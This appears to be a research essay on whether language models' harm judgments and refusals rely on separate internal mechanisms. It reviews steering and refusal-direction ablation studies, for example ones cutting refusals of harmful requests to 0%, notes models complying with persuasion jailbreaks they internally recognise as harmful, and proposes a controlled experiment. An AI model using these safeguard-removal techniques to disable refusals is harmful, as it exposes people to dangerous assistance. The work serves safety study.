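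However, with the refusal direction added, the model denied that making a bomb could cause harm. "No" may have become its default answer, so its correct answer about the cake doesn't show that its judgment is intact.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction directly triggers words of refusal. When a reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it, they accepted that the effect may be shallower than a true refusal. They expected that a steered model not limited to the two prescribed answers would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No". If they are right, the model may still recognise that the bomb is dangerous but report it wrongly. Asking "Is this request safe?" would help test this, because a bias towards "No" would then produce the right answer about the bomb and the wrong one about the cake.

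### Half a double dissociation

On harmless requests, steering along the refusal direction disrupted the model's refusal behavior but not its judgments of harm, while steering along the harm direction disrupted both. This is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require an intervention that disrupts the model's judgments of harm but leaves its refusals normal.

A case where steering impairs the harm judgment but not refusal would be hard to find if refusal depends on that judgment, because errors in the judgment would carry over to refusal. The absence of such a case is therefore weak evidence against separate components.

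A single harm signal with two thresholds could also explain the cake results. Suppose the model refuses a request when the signal exceeds 2 and answers "Certainly", meaning the request is harmful, when it exceeds 4. The cake request starts at 0. A refusal vector that adds 3 makes the model refuse the request but still call it harmless. A harm vector that adds 5 changes both responses.

The bomb results count against this explanation. If the refusal vector strengthened the only harm signal, the model should have become more likely to call the bomb harmful, but it became less likely to. Across both requests, the harm vector moves refusals and "Certainly" answers in the same direction, while the refusal vector moves them in opposite directions. This pattern is Dunn and Kirsner's reversed association, which rules out a single signal with a consistent effect on each response.

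So the result that casts doubt on whether judgment survived is also the best evidence that the two vectors carry different signals. But one of those signals may affect only the wording of the answer, and that would not be enough to show that judging and refusing use separate machinery.

The effect of the harm direction also varies across models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the reply inversion task. Steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and, at first, 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. In a stricter test on Llama, which compared the harm direction with random directions of the same length, steering flipped no replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe".

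### How many refusal directions are there?

The single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found is one of many. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for directions that control refusal without changing answers to harmless requests. They found cones in which every direction has this effect.

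Wollschläger and colleagues also found directions that work independently of one another. They required that intervening on either of two directions leave the other unaffected, because later layers can turn a change along one into a change along the other even when the two are at right angles.

Their search also produced more precise directions. Ablating a difference-of-means refusal direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. Nearly half of the drop therefore came from the choice of vector, not from suppressing refusal itself. The choice of vector could also explain some of the damage to moral judgments that Siu and colleagues observed.

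Several directions may share the same mechanism. Cheng and colleagues traced a circuit for each of their dissimilar refusal vectors, and each circuit could also carry most of the effect of the other vectors. Random circuits of twice the size carried less than 10% of that effect.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of overly vague requests. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The kinds shared a core set of features, and other features mainly affected the style of the refusal.

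Wrongful refusals may work differently from refusals of harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% by steering away from a single direction. But the activations for harmless requests that the model wrongly refused overlapped with those for requests it answered, so the same direction would explain little about why the model refused them.

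### Does judgment survive the loss of refusal?

Reblitz-Richardson tested this most directly by removing a refusal direction from three models and asking them to choose between two answers in each of 48 moral scenarios. The choices were moral judgments rather than ratings of harm.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Moral answers correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
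| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60% |

The intervention changed moral judgments in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 no more than removing random directions did. Llama got seven more scenarios wrong after it, whereas removing random directions left Llama's accuracy at about 75%. After a weaker intervention, Llama got four more scenarios wrong but still refused 90% of harmful requests.

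That last result looks like the missing half of the double dissociation, since judgment got worse while refusal did not. The evidence is fragile because it rests on four scenarios, and Llama's refusals may have had a wider margin than its judgments. Pairing it with the OLMo-3 result would also mean comparing two models with different training, which could itself explain the contrast.

To find out why the models differed, Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's money and one about managing it honestly, and replaced the activations from one with those from the other, either completely or only along a set of moral directions. In OLMo-3, replacing just the moral directions reproduced 66% of the full replacement's effect on moral judgment but only 24% of its effect on refusal. In Llama, a similar test gave 79% for judgment and 85% for refusal.

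Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on much of the same moral information as its judgments, which could explain why both got worse together. OLMo-3's refusals seem to depend on a narrower harm signal and on information outside the moral directions. This contrast is tentative because the confidence interval for a related estimate of the gap between judgment and refusal in OLMo-3 included zero.

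The same study also removed OLMo-3's moral judgment direction, which should have disrupted judgment. Accuracy on 120 moral questions hardly changed, rising from 74% to 76%. But the model refused 74 of 100 harmful requests instead of 62, while removing random directions changed none of its decisions. The direction therefore affected refusal but wasn't necessary for judgment. As with Cho and colleagues' moral vector, it may have captured only part of the moral signal.

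Moral judgment and refusal also develop at different stages of training. OLMo-3's moral directions formed while it was learning to predict text. After the model had been trained into an assistant, these directions had a cosine similarity of about .76 with their earlier versions, compared with only .155 for the refusal direction. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that training models to accept harmful requests barely changed their internal harm signal.

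### What newer measurements add

Several other groups have confirmed that harm and refusal have different directions. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two diverge in some layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and finds a similar structure across five model families. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds that when attackers spread their requests over several messages, harm directions still separate harmful from harmless requests better than refusal directions do.

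*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that in a multilingual model, the harm direction is almost at right angles to the change in activations that accompanies refusal, with cosine similarities of at most .10. Adding the harm direction once had an effect that faded before the output. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that the harm direction made models refuse, so the link between detecting harm and refusing may be weaker in some models than in others.

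At the token just before OLMo-3 starts its reply, a cosine similarity of .1 between two directions is no sign that they are related. Activations at that token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and random directions there can easily reach .4. Reblitz-Richardson calculates that unrelated directions would have an average similarity of about .012 if they were spread evenly across all 4,096 dimensions of the model's activations, in which case .1 would suggest a slight relationship.

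### Recognising harm without acting on it

A model can represent a request as harmful and still carry it out. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) concludes that safety failures in languages with little training data happen because the model's harm signal doesn't lead to refusal.

Requests that reach a model through software tools also produce a recognisable harm signal. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), a harm direction built from ordinary conversations scored a randomly chosen harmful request above a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model.

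Zhao and colleagues used this kind of signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. Using Qwen2's activations, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Qwen2 had complied with these prompts, even though its activations contained the information needed to recognise many of them as harmful.

Stable harm ratings therefore don't guarantee that a model will keep behaving safely. A developer who steers a model to change its tone and then checks only its harm ratings could miss a large drop in refusals. A drop in refusals also doesn't show that the model's judgment of harm has failed.

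Detecting harm information in a model's activations doesn't show that its judgment is intact, because the model may not use that information when it gives a verdict. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering for harmless purposes weakened refusals and made the activations for harmful prompts more like those for harmless ones. The harm judgment might have changed too, and finding out would require asking the same steered model to rate the requests as well as respond to them.

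## Which experiment could tell the explanations apart?

The most informative experiment would have a model judge the same texts for harm and for grammar, select verdicts with equal starting margins, and compare how they change when researchers steer the model and when they remove its components. Steering can test whether safety judgments respond differently only because they usually start with larger margins. Detecting separate or redundant circuitry also requires removing components, one at a time and together.

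### The texts and the questions

The experiment would start with 300 short texts that range from harmless to dangerous, on topics such as storing flour, keeping fireworks at home and building a bomb. At every level of harm, half the texts would be requests and half statements, so that researchers don't mistake a component that detects requests for one that detects harm. Each text would have four versions, ranging from no grammatical errors to three or more. Harm and grammar would then vary independently across the 1,200 texts, as morality and grammar did in Cho and colleagues' sentences.

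The model should judge whether each text is harmful and whether it is well formed, answering each question both as yes or no and as a rating from 1 to 5. Both judgments need both formats because Feldhus and colleagues found that a model can judge the same text differently when the requested format changes. Half of the prompts should instead ask whether the text is harmless or badly formed. A vector that only favors "yes" or high numbers will then push the verdicts in opposite directions under the two wordings. The experimenter should record the probability of every permitted answer.

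Moral wrongness is worth adding as a third question. If moral and safety ratings respond differently to the same interventions, we can infer little about safety from the existing evidence about moral ratings.

People should rate the texts too, although they won't always agree. In Cho and colleagues' study, agreement between raters was .82 for morality and .66 for grammar, where 1 is perfect agreement. Borderline texts may have no right answer, so for these, a failure should mean that an intervention reverses the model's original verdict.

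The experiment would use 100 of the 300 texts to build vectors, 50 to choose layers and strengths, and 150 for the final test. All four versions of a text would stay in the same group.

### Equal margins, comparable vectors and many doses

The margin of a yes-or-no verdict is its log-odds before any intervention. The experiment would pair each grammar verdict with a safety verdict whose margin is within 0.25 of its own. Each text would be used only once, so the 150 test texts give at most 75 pairs. Some pairs should start from "harmful" and "badly formed" and others from "harmless" and "well formed", in case a damaged model has a default answer.

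Matching texts by safety margin can mislead. Suppose margins are usually about 4, and a researcher picks out the few texts with a margin of 1. Some of those margins will be low just because of how the question was worded. If an intervention disrupts the effect of the wording, they may move back towards 4, which would look like resistance to steering. Averaging each margin over several wordings reduces this problem, and checking the pairs with a new wording shows how much of it remains.

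Researchers could build the harm and grammar vectors from the same 100 texts, so that topic and length vary equally for both. They could then project the 50 held-out texts onto each vector and measure how far apart its two groups are relative to the spread within them. If the harm vector separates its groups better, they could rebuild it from fewer texts until both vectors separate their groups about equally well.

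This match will be imperfect because the correlation of .76 that Bhattarai and Alhanai found between separation and steerability leaves about 42% of the variation in steerability unexplained. Matching the vectors on steerability itself would be a mistake, because the experiment is meant to measure how easily each judgment moves.

An experimenter would apply each vector in both directions at about ten strengths, expressed as a percentage of the typical length of an activation at that layer, and plot the log-odds lost on each judgment against the strength. They would stop increasing the strength when the permitted answers together receive less than about 90% of the probability, since the model is then no longer answering the question. They would also test vectors aimed at neither judgment, such as one for formality, and 100 meaningless vectors built from shuffled labels.

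The experimenter would first trace the components that matter for each judgment, as Feldhus and colleagues did. They would then remove these components, first one at a time and then in sets, by replacing their outputs with their average outputs on other texts. For comparison, they would remove at least 100 random sets with the same number and type of components from the same layers. Feldhus and colleagues used three random sets, which is too few. In Qwen2.5 14B, removing those sets left an average score of 63% on clinical knowledge, with a standard deviation of 31 points.

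### What each explanation predicts

These predictions are for pairs with equal starting margins, and damage means log-odds lost.

| Test | Separate circuitry | Redundancy within shared circuitry | Shared circuitry, wider safety margin | Separate and redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin-matched steering with neutral vectors | Dose curves can differ in either direction | Curves coincide, unless later components compensate more for safety | Curves coincide | Curves can differ in either direction |
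| Crossed ablations, one component at a time | Each judgment fails only without its own components | Grammar suffers more, and no removal damages safety alone | Both judgments suffer about equally | Grammar can fail alone, but safety survives |
| Joint ablation of safety components | Safety fails, but one removal may have been enough | Safety fails after several removals, and grammar suffers too | Both suffer about equally | Safety fails after several removals, and grammar survives |
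| Using one judgment's vector on the other | Little effect | Moves both judgments | Moves both judgments about equally | Little effect |
| Random removals | Damage to one judgment doesn't predict damage to the other | Damage to grammar varies more from set to set | Damage to both rises and falls together | No link between the two, and damage to safety varies less |

The wider-margin explanation is the easiest to refute. If doses that reverse grammar verdicts with a margin of 1 don't reverse safety verdicts with the same margin, in both formats and with several neutral vectors, something other than the margin must make the safety verdicts more resistant.

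If the curves coincide, redundancy is still possible, and only the removals can reveal it. In the mixed case, removing a single component isn't enough either, because safety appears to have no components of its own until several have been removed.

Transferring a vector is the weakest of these tests, since separate circuits can write along the same direction.

Removing random components also causes general damage, which tends to hurt both judgments together whichever explanation is right. Performance on unrelated tasks, such as rating the size of animals, gives an estimate of this damage. If removing the traced components does no more harm than removing random ones, the result shows only general damage and supports none of the explanations.

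### One curve or two dimensions?

State-trace analysis can test whether all the interventions act on a single signal, without matching margins, doses or vectors. It plots each intervention as a point, with the grammar score on one axis and the safety score on the other. If the interventions do act on a single signal, and strengthening that signal never lowers either score, the points must lie on one curve that never turns downwards.

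Donald Bamber introduced the method in 1979, and Dunn and Kirsner showed in 1988 that a single signal must produce such a curve under this assumption. *Dimensions in data* (Newell and Dunn, 2008) proposed using the method more widely to overcome flaws in the logic of dissociations.

The table gives an invented example of each outcome. Grammar starts with a margin of 1 and safety with a margin of 4. Each score is the probability of a correct verdict.

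| Intervention | One signal: grammar | One signal: safety | Two signals: grammar | Two signals: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .73 | .98 | .73 | .98 |
| Neutral vector | .50 | .95 | .50 | .95 |
| Grammar vector | .27 | .88 | .12 | .95 |
| Harm vector | .12 | .73 | .62 | .27 |

When both judgments depend on one signal, the neutral vector lowers grammar by 23 points and safety by only 3, which looks like selective failure. But the four interventions rank in the same order on both judgments, so a single rising curve of safety against grammar fits them all. When each judgment has its own signal, the harm vector leaves grammar better than the grammar vector does but safety much worse, so no rising curve can pass through both points.

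This is the crossed pattern that Shallice required of two patients, and state-trace analysis tests for it across all the interventions at once. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, argue that a single dissociation has no evidential value, because a flat score lies on the boundary between a slight fall, which would fit a single curve, and a slight rise, which wouldn't.

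Real scores contain noise, so a researcher also needs a statistical test. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, used a test that finds the set of points closest to the data that has the same order on both tasks. The test then checks whether the data differ from those points by more than chance would explain. They re-analysed experiments on reasoning and category learning that other psychologists had cited as evidence for two kinds of mental process, and found that many of the dissociations fit one curve.

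*In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* (Langsford, Stephens and colleagues, 2019), a study of human grammar judgments, shows how this can happen. In the study, 189 people rated some sentences for how acceptable they sounded and others for whether they were grammatical. The table shows the average ratings, from 0 to 5, for two of the 15 sentence types.

| Type of sentence | Acceptability | Grammaticality |
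|---|---|---|
| Verb fails to agree with its subject | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Clauses nested inside one another | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Agreement errors scored higher than nested clauses on both questions, although changing the question moved the ratings in opposite directions, which might suggest two kinds of judgment. The test didn't reject the hypothesis that a single curve fits all 15 types (p = .18).

That doesn't prove there is a single factor. In Langsford and colleagues' simulations, the test often missed a second factor when the two factors' correlation was above .9. They also note that the test needs at least about eight points. The steering experiment would supply far more. A researcher should estimate the noise by resampling texts, because repeating a run on the same texts gives practically the same answers.

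### When the curve misleads

The main assumption is that a stronger signal never lowers a score. Cho and colleagues' results give a specific reason to doubt this, because moral content interferes with grammar ratings. Suppose a grammar rating is g + bm, where g is the sentence's grammatical quality, m is its moral value and b is the amount of interference. The correlation with g is highest when b is zero and falls when b is either positive or negative. Now suppose the only thing that varies is the amount of moral signal along one vector:

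| Moral signal along the vector | Interference b | Grammar correlation | Moral correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 0.8 | .78 | .92 |
| 0 (ablated) | 0.3 | .96 | .85 |
| −1 (reversed) | −0.2 | .98 | .68 |
| −2 (reversed and doubled) | −0.7 | .82 | .23 |

The grammar correlation rises and then falls, while the moral correlation falls throughout. The points therefore don't fit a curve that always rises or always falls, so the test could wrongly indicate two signals.

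Dunn and colleagues recommend a different measure in such cases. When people trying to detect a faint stimulus become more inclined to answer "yes", their percentage of correct answers can rise and then fall, but their hit and false alarm rates always rise. The equivalent here is to plot the log-odds of "harmful" and "well formed" separately for each kind of text, instead of accuracy or correlations.

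A genuine departure from the curve still doesn't establish separate circuitry. Suppose three heads contribute 2 units each to a safety margin, and contribute 3, 0.5 and 0.5 units to a grammar margin:

| Heads removed | Grammar margin | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 |
| The head that contributes 3 to grammar | 1 | 4 |
| The other two | 3 | 2 |

Grammar is worse after the removal in the second row and safety is worse after the removal in the third, so the points don't fall on the curve, even though every head contributes to both judgments. The plot shows that the heads' contributions differ, and redundancy within shared circuitry can also produce such differences.

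Conversely, several signals can produce one curve if every intervention weakens them in step, as general damage might. Using varied interventions makes this less likely. Their effects should overlap in size, because if one vector causes only light damage and another only heavy damage, we may be unable to tell whether their points belong to the same curve.

### What the critics reply

In *Is state-trace analysis an appropriate tool*, Ashby objects that models with one varying parameter and models with several can each generate any type of plot. Without additional information, then, a plot can't show how many parameters or systems there are. Dunn and colleagues reply that the assumption about rising scores supplies that information. They point out that if a better memory could just as easily lower a memory score as raise it, no experiment on memory would mean anything.

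Ashby and Bamber (2022) narrow the disagreement in *State trace analysis*. They call the method the best available for finding how many parameters vary across tasks, but unsuitable for counting systems. They illustrate this with a cannonball, whose flight depends on two parameters, speed and angle. The data can't be used to determine whether the flight is a single process governed by Newton's laws, two processes that set the speed and the direction, or two processes consisting of the vertical and horizontal motions.

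They also think the assumption about rising scores is unnecessary, since a single parameter traces a single curve even if the curve bends. That is true in theory, but with noisy data, we need many closely spaced points to tell a bent curve from two separate ones. A steering experiment can easily provide those points by varying the dose in small steps.

Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, tested the method on artificial networks of known structure. They trained copies of one network on two kinds of sequence and varied only how fast the copies learned. Most psychologists would call this network a single system, but the slow and fast copies produced two distinct curves. A simpler network with one layer of adjustable connections produced only one curve. The method seems to detect differences much finer than a division into two systems.

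A broken curve would refute the simplest version of the shared-circuitry explanation, in which one signal drives both judgments. Showing whether safety has its own circuitry would require the component removals.

Plotting moral ratings as a third measure makes the method more useful. Ashby and Bamber show that three measures trace a curve if one parameter varies, a surface if two vary, and can fill a volume if three or more vary. If safety and moral ratings lie on one curve when plotted against each other, but neither does when plotted against grammar, that would support using moral ratings as a stand-in for safety.

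### Searching many layers, and repeating the result

With 28 layers and three vectors, there are 84 combinations to check for selective failure, even before varying the steering strength. The main result should therefore come from a single layer and strength, chosen using the 50 texts set aside for this purpose and tested once on the other 150.

A researcher who also wants to search every layer can use the matched pairs to correct for the search. If margins explain everything, it shouldn't matter which verdict in a pair is about safety. The researcher can therefore randomly swap the labels "safety" and "grammar" within pairs, keeping each swap the same at every layer and dose, and record the largest gap between the judgments anywhere in the search. After 1,000 such shuffles, the largest gap with the real labels is convincing if it exceeds at least 950 of the shuffled ones. Dividing the usual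 threshold of .05 by 84 would be simpler but too strict, because neighbouring layers give similar results.

The experiment should then be repeated in several model families. Feldhus and colleagues found that the evaluator was separate from general knowledge in some of their five models but not in others. Cho and colleagues found that models from the same family resemble one another, so five Qwen models would be weaker evidence than one model from each of five families. If the direction of each family's result were random, all five would match a prediction made in advance one time in 32.

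The experiment should also include more than one model size from each family. In the larger Qwen and Gemma models that Feldhus and colleagues studied, the most important connections varied between halves of the data, while the components stayed much the same. They suggest that judgments in these models pass through several equivalent pathways. If so, results from a small model could underestimate how redundant safety judgments are in a large one.

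### Does safety training create the resistance?

Cho and colleagues suspect that training puts more emphasis on morality, which could make moral judgments harder to disturb. In three model families, they compared base models (the original text predictors) with the trained assistants. Moral and grammar projections were correlated in both, so the overlap exists before assistant training. But they didn't compare how much an intervention disrupts each version's judgments.

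Running the whole experiment on both versions would do that, but it wouldn't isolate safety training, because assistants also learn to follow instructions and answer questions in a set format. It would be better to train two copies of a base model on the same instructions, adding examples of recognising and refusing harmful requests for one copy and an equal number of ordinary examples for the other.

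All three models should get the same prompt with the same worked examples, since a base model may not understand the task without them. Each model also needs its own vectors, because training can rotate the directions a model uses. A harm vector taken from the base model might fail in the safety-trained copy only because that copy represents harm along a different direction.

Grammar provides a baseline for changes that affect everything. Suppose a fixed dose costs matched grammar and safety verdicts these amounts of log-odds:

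| Model | Grammar | Safety | Safety loss as a share of grammar loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Trained without safety examples | 1.5 | 1.5 | 100% |
| Trained with safety examples | 1.5 | 0.6 | 40% |

In this invented result, ordinary training makes both judgments somewhat harder to steer, and safety examples protect safety judgments in particular. If safety training only widened the margins, the last row would also show 100%, because the pairs start from equal margins. Wider margins would still make safety verdicts harder to steer on typical texts, where the margins aren't matched.

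If the share falls, joint ablation in the two trained copies can help explain why. If training added spare components, safety judgments in the safety-trained copy should survive removals that break them in the other copy. If the same removals break both copies, the protection probably comes from something else, such as later layers that correct a disturbed signal. If the base model already resists steering as strongly as the safety-trained copy, the resistance must come from learning to predict text.
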